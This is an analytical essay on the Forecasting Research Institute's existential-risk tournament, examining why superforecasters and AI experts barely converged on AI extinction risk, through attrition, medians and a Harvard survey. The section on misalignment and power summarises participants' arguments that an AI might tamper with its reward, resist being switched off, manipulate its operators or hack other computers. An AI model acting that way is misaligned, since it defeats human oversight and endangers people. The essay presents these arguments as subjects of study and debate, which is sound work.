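This tests where the groups ended up, and it can't show how much they had already conceded. An ideal version would start from the medians at the end of the second stage, just before the two groups met. Still, under this formula, giving any positive weight to the experts' opinion would raise the superforecasters' estimates, and those estimates reportedly fell. The superforecasters may have given the experts no weight. Or their estimates may have fallen sharply while they talked among themselves and then risen a little after they met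 the experts, in which case the net change would hide a small persuasive effect.

Both benchmarks also include no new information except the other group's estimate. But participants exchanged arguments too, and a superforecaster who found the experts' arguments weaker than expected could reasonably have lowered their estimate.

### The experts' large revision on AI spending

The experts changed their forecasts a great deal on at least one AI question, which was about spending on computing power in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post comparing the tournament's forecasts with a well-known model of AI timelines, the domain experts' median for 2030 fell from $10 billion to $180 million, a 56-fold drop. The superforecasters started much lower and moved up a little, so the two groups' forecasts moved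 closer together.

If the AI experts had lowered their 3% estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 by a factor of 7.9, they would have matched the superforecasters' final median. The experts were evidently willing to revise their estimates substantially when something persuaded them.

People who forecast low spending had fairly concrete arguments. They said that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years and that big companies were cutting back. They expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size, and a shortage of data to keep language models small. An expert could check much of this against published figures, whereas there are no past cases of extinction caused by advanced AI to check a forecast against.

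Some participants argued for lower forecasts because the most expensive experiments might never become public. One reader of the working paper pointed out that this shouldn't have lowered anyone's forecast, because the question also covered secret experiments, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if no authoritative source existed. The same reader thought the experts' forecasts had been too low even before they came down.

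Fewer people may also have revised their forecasts than the size of the fall suggests. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a companion post on another model of AI timelines, reports that only five to seven domain experts answered the questions it used, so it gives results for all experts together. In a group that small, one person can change the median a lot. Suppose five experts forecast $100 million, $180 million, $10 billion, $12 billion and $20 billion (invented numbers again). The median is $10 billion. If only the middle expert changes their forecast, to $150 million, the median falls to $180 million.

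Few people gave both an early and a late forecast, so the estimate might have fallen from $10 billion to $180 million because the superforecasters persuaded a group of experts, because one or two people made a big correction, or because different people were answering.

Agreement about AI spending also did little to produce agreement about extinction risk. At the end of the tournament, the participants most worried about AI expected the largest AI experiment of 2030 to cost $156 million, and the least worried expected $100 million. The closeness of these forecasts supports one superforecaster's doubt that the spending question was central enough to the dispute to change anyone's view of catastrophe.

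### Disagreement within each group

Individual forecasts varied widely within each camp, which a comparison of the medians doesn't show. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. At least a tenth of them put the risk at or below 0.00002%, or one in five million.

As a ratio, the median superforecaster's estimate was much closer to the median AI expert's than to those of the most sceptical tenth of superforecasters. The median expert's estimate was about eight times higher, while the sceptics' estimates were lower by a factor of at least 19,000. In percentage points, the median superforecaster was closer to the sceptics, with a gap of less than 0.4 points to even the most extreme of them, compared with 2.6 points to the median expert.

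Ratios and log-odds can exaggerate the differences between very small probabilities. A forecaster who writes one in a million and another who writes one in a trillion are 13.8 apart in log-odds, more than six times the gap between the two groups' medians for 2100. Yet they would probably give much the same advice about AI, and neither can tell two such numbers apart by experience. Some of the spread among the sceptics may therefore reflect only an arbitrary choice of how many zeros to type.

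The AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were less scattered. Two of the 29 experts gave estimates far below the rest, and the others were spread fairly evenly between 0.1% and near certainty. Some therefore gave lower estimates than the median superforecaster, and the five AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24%. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' estimates spanned about ten orders of magnitude, possibly because most people consider extinction within eight years extremely unlikely but don't agree on what probability that means.

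The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is not much help with data like these, because one extreme answer can account for most of it. FRI reported a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points for the superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2030, 26,000 times their final median. The single first-stage answer of 21.9% would produce a standard deviation of 2.3 points even if the other 87 superforecasters had all answered zero. An FRI researcher acknowledged that the 2.6-point figure was a little misleading.

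### What the intervals around the medians mean

The organizers also calculated a 95% interval for each median by bootstrapping. For the superforecasters, a computer draws 88 forecasts at random from the 88 real ones, allowing repeats, and takes the median. It does this thousands of times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of these medians. The interval estimates how much the median might have differed if the organizers had recruited other people of the same kind.

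In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader noted that the top of the superforecasters' interval for extinction from any cause by 2100 was only twice the bottom. Another replied that the interval describes the median member of the group and does not reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty.

A group that disagrees so widely can have such a narrow interval because the interval for the median depends only on the forecasts near the middle. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for 88 people runs roughly from the 35th-lowest forecast to the 54th. The 34 lowest forecasts could all fall to zero and the 34 highest could all rise to 100% without changing the interval. For 29 AI experts, it runs roughly from the 10th to the 20th, so it covers a larger share of the group and is usually wider.

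A narrow interval is good evidence that recruiting a few different superforecasters would not have changed the median much. It is not evidence that the median is close to the true risk, since 88 people can share the same mistake. The interval also doesn't correct for the experts' self-selection, because resampling draws only from the people who volunteered.

Comparing the intervals is also the wrong way to judge whether a group changed its mind. If every superforecaster cut their estimate by a third between two stages, the median would fall by a third too. But if each interval were a factor of two wide, the intervals before and after would overlap, and a reader might conclude that the group hadn't changed its mind. A better test is to resample the participants, keeping each person's early and late forecasts together, and calculate the change in the median each time. This works only for participants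 who answered at both stages.

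## Which participants moved and which dropped out

Both groups lowered their forecasts, the AI experts by more than the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the first stage, when everyone forecast in private, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the experts' median had halved to 3% and the superforecasters' had fallen by about a quarter, to 0.38%.

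The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, from 12 to 7.9 as a ratio, and from 2.5 to 2.1 in log-odds. All of the narrowing came from the experts. The superforecasters' revision widened the gap, which would have ended at 1.8 in log-odds if they had stayed at 0.5%. Karger rounded both ratios to about ten in the interview and said that anyone who cares only about ratios would see little convergence.

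One superforecaster who went through the results found no clear pattern in whether the 15 general existential-risk experts moved towards the average or became more worried, and thought this odd. But a pattern would be hard to see in so few people, and only about seven of them finished if they dropped out at the same rate as the other experts.

The remaining experts specialized in pathogens, nuclear weapons or climate, and some had little to say about AI. One biology expert recalled going along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions. If many specialists did the same, their forecasts would have moved towards the crowd's without anyone persuading them.

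Karger offered two possible reasons why the AI experts' forecasts fell. The superforecasters may have persuaded them, or news during the tournament may have reassured them, because people were paying more attention to AI safety. He said the convergence had a p-value below 0.05 if one treats the forecasts as independent, meaning that a change at least this large would have had a less than 5% chance of appearing if there had been no real shift. But he advised against putting much weight on that result.

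His caution makes sense, because teammates spent months reading each other's comments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each team had four AI experts and that changes of mind within a team had a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average change would then be 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9 times what it would be for independent forecasters, and a p-value of 0.046 would become about 0.15. The correction for a median is a bit different, but it also raises the p-value.

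### The most active participants

The Forecasting Research Institute found that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. This is evidence against the explanation that forecasts moved little overall because many people skimmed the discussion. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because the people who posted most may also have had the firmest views. The finding also doesn't include how many people changed their AI forecasts, or by how much.

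Some individuals did make big changes. One superforecaster raised their estimate of extinction from causes other than humans from 0.01% to 2% after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would count. The same superforecaster had less success changing other people's minds about AI. Their main success was with a participant who didn't see how an AI could ever understand causality. The superforecaster pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. But the superforecaster suspected that the participant had other objections and never got round to describing them.

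A second superforecaster recalled that after the teams merged, participants discussed AI a lot but rarely changed each other's minds. The biology expert recalled being unable to persuade superforecasters to raise their estimates of biological risk, partly because the rules barred participants from discussing dangerous details.

One expert remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, which can be true even though the superforecasters' median fell. Suppose this expert persuaded six superforecasters who had started below the median on AI extinction to move well above it. With 88 forecasts ordered from lowest to highest, the median lies between the 44th and 45th, and these six changes would move it to between the original 50th and 51st. That is still inside the median's 95% interval, which runs roughly from the 35th to the 54th.

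Six converts would also be a lot for one person, since each participant dealt with only a small share of the other participants. The expert also didn't say which risks these people had reconsidered, so some of the changes may not have been about AI.

Of the 163 participants who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, seven put it at exactly zero. By Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, though most of the seven probably meant "negligible".

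### Who left

Of the 169 participants, 111 completed all four stages. A footnote in Karger and colleagues' 2025 journal article divides them into 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. This report takes the footnote from *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the article with the 2023 working paper. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the comparison for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research. It is labeled unverified, but these numbers fit the working paper's overall attrition rate of about 34%.

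By that count, 17 of the 89 superforecasters (19%) and 41 of the 80 experts (51%) left before the end. Superforecasters' share of the participants therefore rose from 53% at the start to 65% at the end. One superforecaster guessed that this imbalance put mild peer pressure on the experts who remained.

The table shows how departures alone could have lowered the AI experts' median, using an invented group of nine, four of whom leave.

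| Stage | Forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First, nine experts | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 6% |
| Last, five experts | 0.5%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 40% | 3% |

All five experts who stayed gave the same answer twice, yet the median fell by half, as the real AI experts' median did. It fell because three of the four who left had answered above it. Even if the expert at 2% had gone up to 2.9%, someone who saw only the medians would still think the group had become less worried.

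People with higher estimates may have been somewhat likelier to drop out. In both groups, those who answered FRI's survey after the tournament had a lower median estimate than the group as a whole. But the samples are small, and at least one person who left was a sceptic. This participant, who was neither an academic nor a superforecaster, put a lot of thought into the first stage, then lost interest when nobody on the team, themselves included, started a discussion. They had also tired of rewording the same general doubt about extinction for each question.

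The organizers appear to have kept the forecasts of people who left. According to the footnote, they used such data where relevant, and 88 superforecasters appear in the final results on AI extinction though only 72 completed every stage. If FRI carried each leaver's last forecast forward, the median in the invented example would have stayed at 6%. But carrying old forecasts forward creates the opposite problem. It makes a group look more stubborn than it may have been, because someone who left in July could not update their forecast in September.

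Karger called attrition "a big problem" for measuring changes in belief, and said it might lead people to underestimate how much participants would have updated if everyone had stayed. He was much less worried about the final estimates. He thought that most of the people who left wouldn't have updated much anyway, and that the final forecasts were therefore close to what FRI would have seen with no attrition.

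That is hard to check, because nobody knows what the people who dropped out would have thought in October. Karger also said that the people who stayed "didn't change their minds much", but the AI experts' median forecast halved. He may have meant participants in general, among whom the AI experts were a minority, or the fall may have come from a few experts. The median of 29 forecasts is the 15th when ranked, so if several experts had forecasts between 3% and 6%, a few of them revising downwards could have halved it.

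Comparing each person's first and last forecasts, and leaving out anyone who gave only one, would show how much of the halving came from turnover. Karger loosely made this comparison when he remarked on those who stuck around, but he gave no number and didn't separate out the AI experts. Other researchers can do the calculation with the replication files that came with the journal article. Without it, the halving could reflect persuasion, reassuring news, turnover or some mixture.

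Karger said that three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and would rather do crossword puzzles or read. He suspected that some of the most worried experts had also stayed away, to spend the time reducing the risks. If both are true, the participants' views were closer together at the start than those of the wider groups they came from.

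Because participants had hardly updated their forecasts during the tournament, FRI changed its methods for a later study of nuclear risk. Karger said it surveyed about 100 experts instead of asking them to debate online for four months, since he thought first answers were well worth having on their own.

### What outside reviewers said

The Unjournal published two reviews of the working paper in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers questioned, among other things, whether the organizers had adequately considered attrition bias. They also criticized the paper for performing no statistical inference, not estimating how far forecasts depended on one another, and giving confidence intervals that failed to capture the uncertainty properly.

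The reviewers' complaint about inference is a little too broad, because the organizers did calculate bootstrapped intervals around their medians. But the complaint is fair on whether a median changed, since those intervals don't test that.

The organizers did not respond to the Unjournal in writing. The journal article discusses attrition less than the working paper did, and it adds no formal analysis of attrition bias or new statistical tests. This doesn't necessarily mean they rejected the criticism, because the journal's own review process was probably well under way when the Unjournal's reviews appeared. The journal accepted the article about three months later, around November 2024. The closest thing to a reply is Karger's September 2024 interview, in which he largely agreed with the criticism about attrition.

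### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

A much smaller study did compare the same people before and after they heard arguments about AI risk. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

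*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an audience's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both before and after the event. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

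| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The less people knew about the subject, the more likely they were to raise their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models trained on human writing are easier to align with human values. But they also say that the evidence for a downward trend, which comes from only two people, is weak.

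The tournament's AI experts fit this pattern, since they also moved down, but its superforecasters don't. Most of the superforecasters knew less about AI than the experts did, so if they had responded like the Harvard newcomers, their median should have risen, but it fell slightly. This may be because the newcomers heard mainly from one advocate for an hour, whereas the superforecasters spent months reading arguments on both sides, many of them from other sceptical superforecasters.

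The participants were also very different. People who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range before Soares spoke. FRI recorded its final forecasts months after the first ones, but the Harvard audience answered again right after the event, when some may have felt they ought to report more worry. The organizers waited until the second survey to ask how much people had previously heard, so the event could have affected how they described themselves. Attrition was a problem even over a single evening. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 (31%) don't appear in the second, and the matched results leave them out.

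The comparison is also limited because attendees chose from seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". The tournament's final medians, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, both fall in that range, so a superforecaster who fully adopted the AI experts' view would have counted as unmoved at Harvard.

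## What the two groups argued about AI

The best record of the dispute is the merged teams' written rationales, and Hadshar quotes from nine of them. The writers usually sorted people by how high their forecasts were, so the "sceptics" and the "concerned" participants only roughly match the two groups. They also seldom recorded how many people held a view. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants wrote about a million words on AI, and that the organizers' summary reflects the judgment of the researchers and assistants who condensed that text.

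Most of the arguments were about four steps on the way to extinction: whether advanced AI arrives in time, whether it pursues goals that people did not intend, whether it gains power, and whether it then kills nearly everyone. Modest disagreements at each step can produce a large one at the end. Suppose someone gives each step a 42% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the four gives about 3%, the AI experts' final median. Someone who gives each step 25% arrives at 0.39%, almost the same as the superforecasters' median. (The step probabilities are invented.)

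In some exchanges, the two groups never discussed the steps of the argument. Karger remembered experts basing their forecasts on Toby Ord's book and superforecasters replying that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, after which neither side made any progress.

### Whether advanced AI arrives this century

The sceptics pointed out that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. One team cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil and judged that most of his forecasts for 2019 had come too early. Sceptics added that specialists tend to be too optimistic about how fast their own field will advance. One superforecaster recalled that many others saw the latest progress as more of the same hype and pointed to the internet, which had done less for economic growth than its promoters predicted.

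Many sceptics also doubted that existing methods would produce general intelligence. AI systems had been improving largely because companies trained bigger models on more data, and these sceptics thought this would stop working too soon. The field would then need a breakthrough, which would be very hard to predict. One team noted that earlier machine learning methods had also advanced quickly before reaching their limits. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential while it lasts, so the trend alone can't show how much further it will go.

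The concerned participants answered by pointing to recent results. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. One participant listed four newer systems that could write text, solve mathematics problems, write programs and make pictures, and thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these very unlikely by 2022. On this view, the track record now favoured the concerned side because progress had started to move faster than forecast. In Hadshar's companion post on AI timelines, one team reports that the date Metaculus users expected for general AI had moved 15 years earlier within months.

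Sceptics replied that the surprises had come in separate, narrow tasks. Concerned participants could point to Gato, a single system from the AI company DeepMind that handled many tasks, but a sceptic could still say it did none of them well enough to count.

Most superforecasters didn't conclude from the history of hype that AI won't arrive by 2100. That history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of the year AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to think it won't arrive in the next 78 years. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters also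 gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 87%. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, but neither set of answers shows an eightfold disagreement.

### Whether it would be misaligned

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. An AI expert on one team gave the most detailed argument that this would happen, and it starts from the way developers train many systems, by giving them a numerical reward for good behaviour:

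1. A capable system may find it cheaper to tamper with the reward than to earn it.
2. People who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the system or switch it off.
3. The system would foresee this, and could protect its reward only by stopping them.
4. It would also want ever more computing power to keep raising the reward, and would take the materials from whatever was available, including what people need to live.

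None of the sceptical replies that Hadshar quotes answers this argument directly. One team's sceptics doubted that AI systems would bear people any ill will and thought they would be more likely to control humans, as a useful resource, than to destroy them. But the expert's argument doesn't require ill will. Another participant imagined a system that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting, regardless of the harm to living things. A better objection would have challenged the argument's first step, which assumes that a trained system cares about the reward itself and not about the tasks that earned it.

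The sceptics put more effort into arguing that people would solve the problem in time. They said that AI safety had become a popular research topic and that forecasters tend to underrate defences nobody has invented yet. They also argued that developers could build in fail-safes, restrict each system to a narrow job, or use some AI systems to monitor others.

The concerned side replied that safety research was falling behind. They cited a forecasting contest on the site Hypermind, in which people had predicted too little progress on most AI benchmarks but too much on the one benchmark related to safety. The person who raised this evidence admitted that it was a single data point. Others worried that companies would put profit first, or that fast progress would leave only a few chances to get a powerful system right.

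### Whether people would give it power

One sceptic wrote, "I just don't see AI being given enough control over anything dangerous enough". Some members of several teams expected people to keep a human in charge of critical systems because the danger of doing otherwise would be obvious.

Teams disagreed about whether armed forces would use AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. One team argued that a nuclear exchange already involves long delays, so a machine's quick decisions would bring no advantage and would add the risk of misreading a sensor. Another team argued that armed forces want to respond faster to a suspected attack, and that this will push them to bring AI into the decision, in the mistaken belief that it is less likely to launch by accident. Knowing more about machine learning would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about how generals behave.

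Concerned participants also thought people might gradually hand over control to AI because each step would be convenient. A society could come to rely on AI for its power grid and food supply without deciding to put AI in charge. They thought an AI system might also take control without permission, by hacking into other computers or manipulating the people who ran them. One team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself, passes a test in which it starts a simulated nuclear war, and then decides to prove itself by starting a real one.

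The sceptics' main answer was regulation. One participant suggested that the countries where most AI researchers want to live could pass laws steering them towards safer work. Concerned participants doubted that governments would act in time, because the threat sounds strange and people face more immediate dangers, such as cancer and car accidents. They also thought that a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. National laws would do little to prevent this unless nearly every country with the necessary computers adopted them, although the cost of training large models would limit the number of developers to watch.

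### Whether it could and would kill nearly everyone

The sceptics argued most concretely about whether an AI could kill enough people to meet the tournament's definition of extinction. It would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who don't depend on the rest of civilization. Either group alone is larger than 5,000.

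An AI would also need a reason to go after these people. Even a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every jungle village for raw material. A system trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to attack people who couldn't switch it off. One team compared them to raccoons, which an AI would also have no motive to exterminate.

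The concerned participants replied that an AI would not need to hunt anyone down if it made the whole planet unliveable. Computers work best at lower temperatures than people do, so an AI might cool the Earth for its own benefit. Removing the oxygen would kill the tribes along with everyone else. The sceptics' point about motive does not apply to such scenarios, though the sceptics could still doubt that any AI would be able to carry them out.

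Some participants argued that if an AI became good enough at AI research to design a better version of itself, that version could design another, and the process might soon produce abilities that nobody can now foresee. One participant guessed that AI would begin to speed up its own development after computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, had grown by another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude. Others listed what such a system might use against people, including engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanobots and control of supply chains.

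The concerned group could answer almost any practical objection by saying that an AI that improved itself might become intelligent enough to find a way round it. The sceptics replied that designing a new pathogen takes many laboratory experiments as well as intelligence, and that someone would then have to manufacture and spread it, possibly with the help of its intended victims. They also argued that an AI would need time to take over mines, chip supplies and robot factories, and that several nuclear-armed states would try to stop it in the meantime. They added that AI might speed up the development of vaccines and other defences.

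Much therefore depended on how quickly intelligence turns into physical power, but the tournament had no question directly about that. One superforecaster later wished the participants had spent their time on how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

The argument about remote populations explains little of the gap between the groups, although the teams returned to it often. Most of the gap already appeared in their forecasts of catastrophe, which many people in remote places such as the Sahara could survive.

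### How much of the gap timelines explain

In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly as such systems would. If the groups had disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, their answers to this question should have been similar.

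A second version assumed that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2070. The survey defined this as world output in some year being more than 15% above its previous peak. The table compares the median answers with the same people's final tournament forecasts.

| Extinction estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 2.2 |
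| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 1.8 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 1.1 |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the ratio between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 only from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement remains. The absolute gap grows from 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

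The survey also asked how likely AGI was by 2070, and the medians were 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts. Multiplying each group's chance of AGI by its chance of extinction given AGI yields 0.13% and 1.2%, about a ninefold difference. The timelines contribute a factor of 1.5 to this, and the danger once AGI exists contributes a factor of six. (Medians don't have to multiply neatly in this way, so the split is approximate.)

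Timing matters more when transformative AI is defined by rapid economic growth. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of it arriving by 2070 and the AI experts gave 15%. Those estimates differ by a factor of four, while the groups' estimates of extinction given transformative AI differ by a factor of three. Many superforecasters seem to have expected very capable AI without expecting it to transform the economy quickly. Karger called growth a key mechanism behind the disagreement about risk, and said that in the tournament the AI experts gave a 25% chance of a year of such growth by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

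But that 25% came from only five AI experts. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey, their median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. Their answers also conflict with each other. They gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but only a 5% chance that the growth that defines it would happen by 2100, and an event can't become less likely with 30 more years to happen. Some of them probably took "transformative AI" to mean something other than a growth rate. The rows of the table that use this definition are not very reliable.

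The rows on AGI have a problem too, because they compare answers to different questions. The tournament asked whether AI would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, but the survey asked for the probability of human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. Someone who read the question literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. The answers happen to equal the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, which were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts of all kinds. Assuming AGI may therefore have raised the respondents' estimates much less than the comparison with 0.225% and 2% suggests.

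The expert sample is also small, with 21 answers to the tournament question and 23 to the survey. People answered the survey between November 2022 and February 2023 and were not paid for accuracy. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, which could explain some of the difference between the tournament forecasts and the survey answers. Still, both groups answered the same survey questions, and it would take a large distortion affecting only one group to turn a sixfold gap into agreement.

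The groups' estimates were closer when the survey extended the deadline to 2200. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. This suggests that many superforecasters expected the danger to develop more slowly, although another century also leaves more time for extinction from other causes. A 2023 study with 22 participants found a similar pattern over a thousand years. Sceptics put the chance of a broader set of disasters at 30%, and concerned participants put it at 40%.

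### What both groups would have funded

Despite all this, both groups put AI first for extra money and researchers. Only the superforecasters' final answer on how to divide $50 billion from scratch put nuclear weapons ahead of AI. That was the only question about total spending, and both groups gave AI its smallest share there. Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded compared with other risks. If so, a superforecaster could want most of the next $10,000 to go to AI but still think nuclear weapons deserved a larger total budget. This fits the superforecasters' forecasts, which rated nuclear catastrophe as more likely than AI catastrophe.

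People who agree on shares can still disagree widely about how much money to spend. Someone who puts the risk of AI extinction at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% can both rank AI first, but the second person has reason to support a far bigger budget or much costlier restrictions on AI companies. Karger thought the groups might still agree on many policies, such as legal liability for AI systems.

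## The organizers' explanations and how well they hold

The organizers' explanation for the lack of movement changed over time. In the abstract of the 2023 working paper, they left it as a puzzle for later research. Morris, who wrote a post with FRI about its plans, reports that the team had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together and wanted to rule out "fluky method-specific factors" as the reason it hadn't. In September 2024, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about several faults in the tournament's design, but the biggest lesson Karger drew was that strongly held beliefs are very hard to change. In the 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues favoured a psychological explanation, that people look for evidence confirming what they already think when nobody will check their forecasts soon.

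More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different advice. If the format was the problem, a better-run debate should produce more agreement. If participants were mainly looking for support for their own views, a longer debate might just help them find more.

### Thin engagement

Changing someone's mind about AI usually requires finding the belief their forecast depends on and giving them a reason to doubt it. That takes several exchanges, and exchanges on the tournament's platform were slow. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject and had to rely on their own notes. This person had spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics, and found most other people's notes hastily written and hard to read. Another participant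 had often changed their mind in conversation but wasn't sure they had ever done so in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls.

The software made this worse. One superforecaster had to click through many pages to find new comments, and said forecasts were often hidden from others because the people making them had entered something in the wrong order. Some teams were also mostly silent. A participant whom the organizers apparently counted as a superforecaster recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. One member of that group believed that no existential catastrophe could happen unless God decided to end the world.

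People on both sides also complained that the other side knew too little. A superforecaster who took AI risk seriously hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts they dealt with. A participant who disagreed with those worried about AI thought most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their position. Both may have been right about the people they met, but people in a long argument often come to think this about their opponents, and neither participant could test it.

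Participants wrote five million words, but across 169 people and 59 questions that averages only about 500 words per person per question, including the written reasons for each forecast as well as the debate. AI got more discussion than most topics, with about a million words, or nearly 6,000 per participant. The discussion of AI was therefore probably less thin than the discussion of, say, volcanoes, but the AI estimates still moved little.

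It's also possible that the disagreement led people to stop replying. Those who had heard the other side's case and found it weak had little reason to continue, and one superforecaster thought that most of the useful discussion was over within a couple of weeks. A reader of the comment threads couldn't easily tell whether a team had given up too early or had nothing left to say.

Karger, who had followed the conversations as an administrator, agreed that their quality varied. Some were excellent, and some "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But Karger pointed out that critics can always say a study's participants should have spent more time on it, and thought this tournament had engaged experts and superforecasters more than any earlier study of these topics.

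That is a fair reply to a complaint about hours, but it doesn't address the complaints about slow replies, text-only threads and too many questions. Karger accepted some of those, and would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure if FRI ran the tournament again.

Karger also remembered exchanges on other questions in which someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had missed, and the teammate thanked them and revised the forecast. So people could persuade each other in this format, at least when one had a checkable fact that the other lacked. The AI experts' 56-fold cut to their spending forecast is another example, if it came from persuasion. Poor engagement may have made agreement on AI extinction harder, but on its own it doesn't explain why agreement was so much harder on that question than on others on the same platform.

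Morris describes a stricter format that the organizers wanted to try next. Each side would have to show that it fully understood the other's argument before replying, for example by passing an "ideological Turing test", which means writing out the opponents' case so well that they can't tell it from one of their own. The other side would then have to show that it understood the reply. This would at least stop people from arguing past each other, but longer and better-organized discussion brought little agreement in the 2023 study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

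### Public commitment

After the private first stage, teammates could see one another's forecasts. Someone who has spent weeks defending a 5% forecast to a dozen people may be embarrassed to lower it to 1%, even if they have been losing confidence in it. If so, participants' private opinions may have moved further than their recorded forecasts.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, reduces this pressure by keeping the whole process anonymous. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator then sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and they answer again, usually for several rounds. Members can change their minds without losing face because the others don't know who held which view.

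The tournament kept Delphi's private start and repeated rounds, but replaced the coordinator's anonymous summary with open discussion in teams.

There is little direct evidence that defending forecasts in front of others made participants less willing to change them. Testing this would have required keeping some teams anonymous throughout and comparing them with the rest. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which is consistent with this explanation because they had defended their forecasts most often. But they may simply have held firmer views.

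Several details suggest that the effect was small. The participant who waited a week for replies described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and felt no connection with any of them. It's hard to lose face in front of anonymous strangers. Where the software hid people's forecasts, they had no public number to defend. The AI experts' median for extinction also halved after the first stage, which counts against the idea that visible forecasts kept people from changing their minds, though some of that fall may be due to experts leaving the tournament.

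Embarrassment may have affected superforecasters differently because many of them already knew each other. They had more reputation at stake within the tournament, but they also belong to a community that admires people for changing their minds when the evidence changes. It isn't obvious which would have mattered more.

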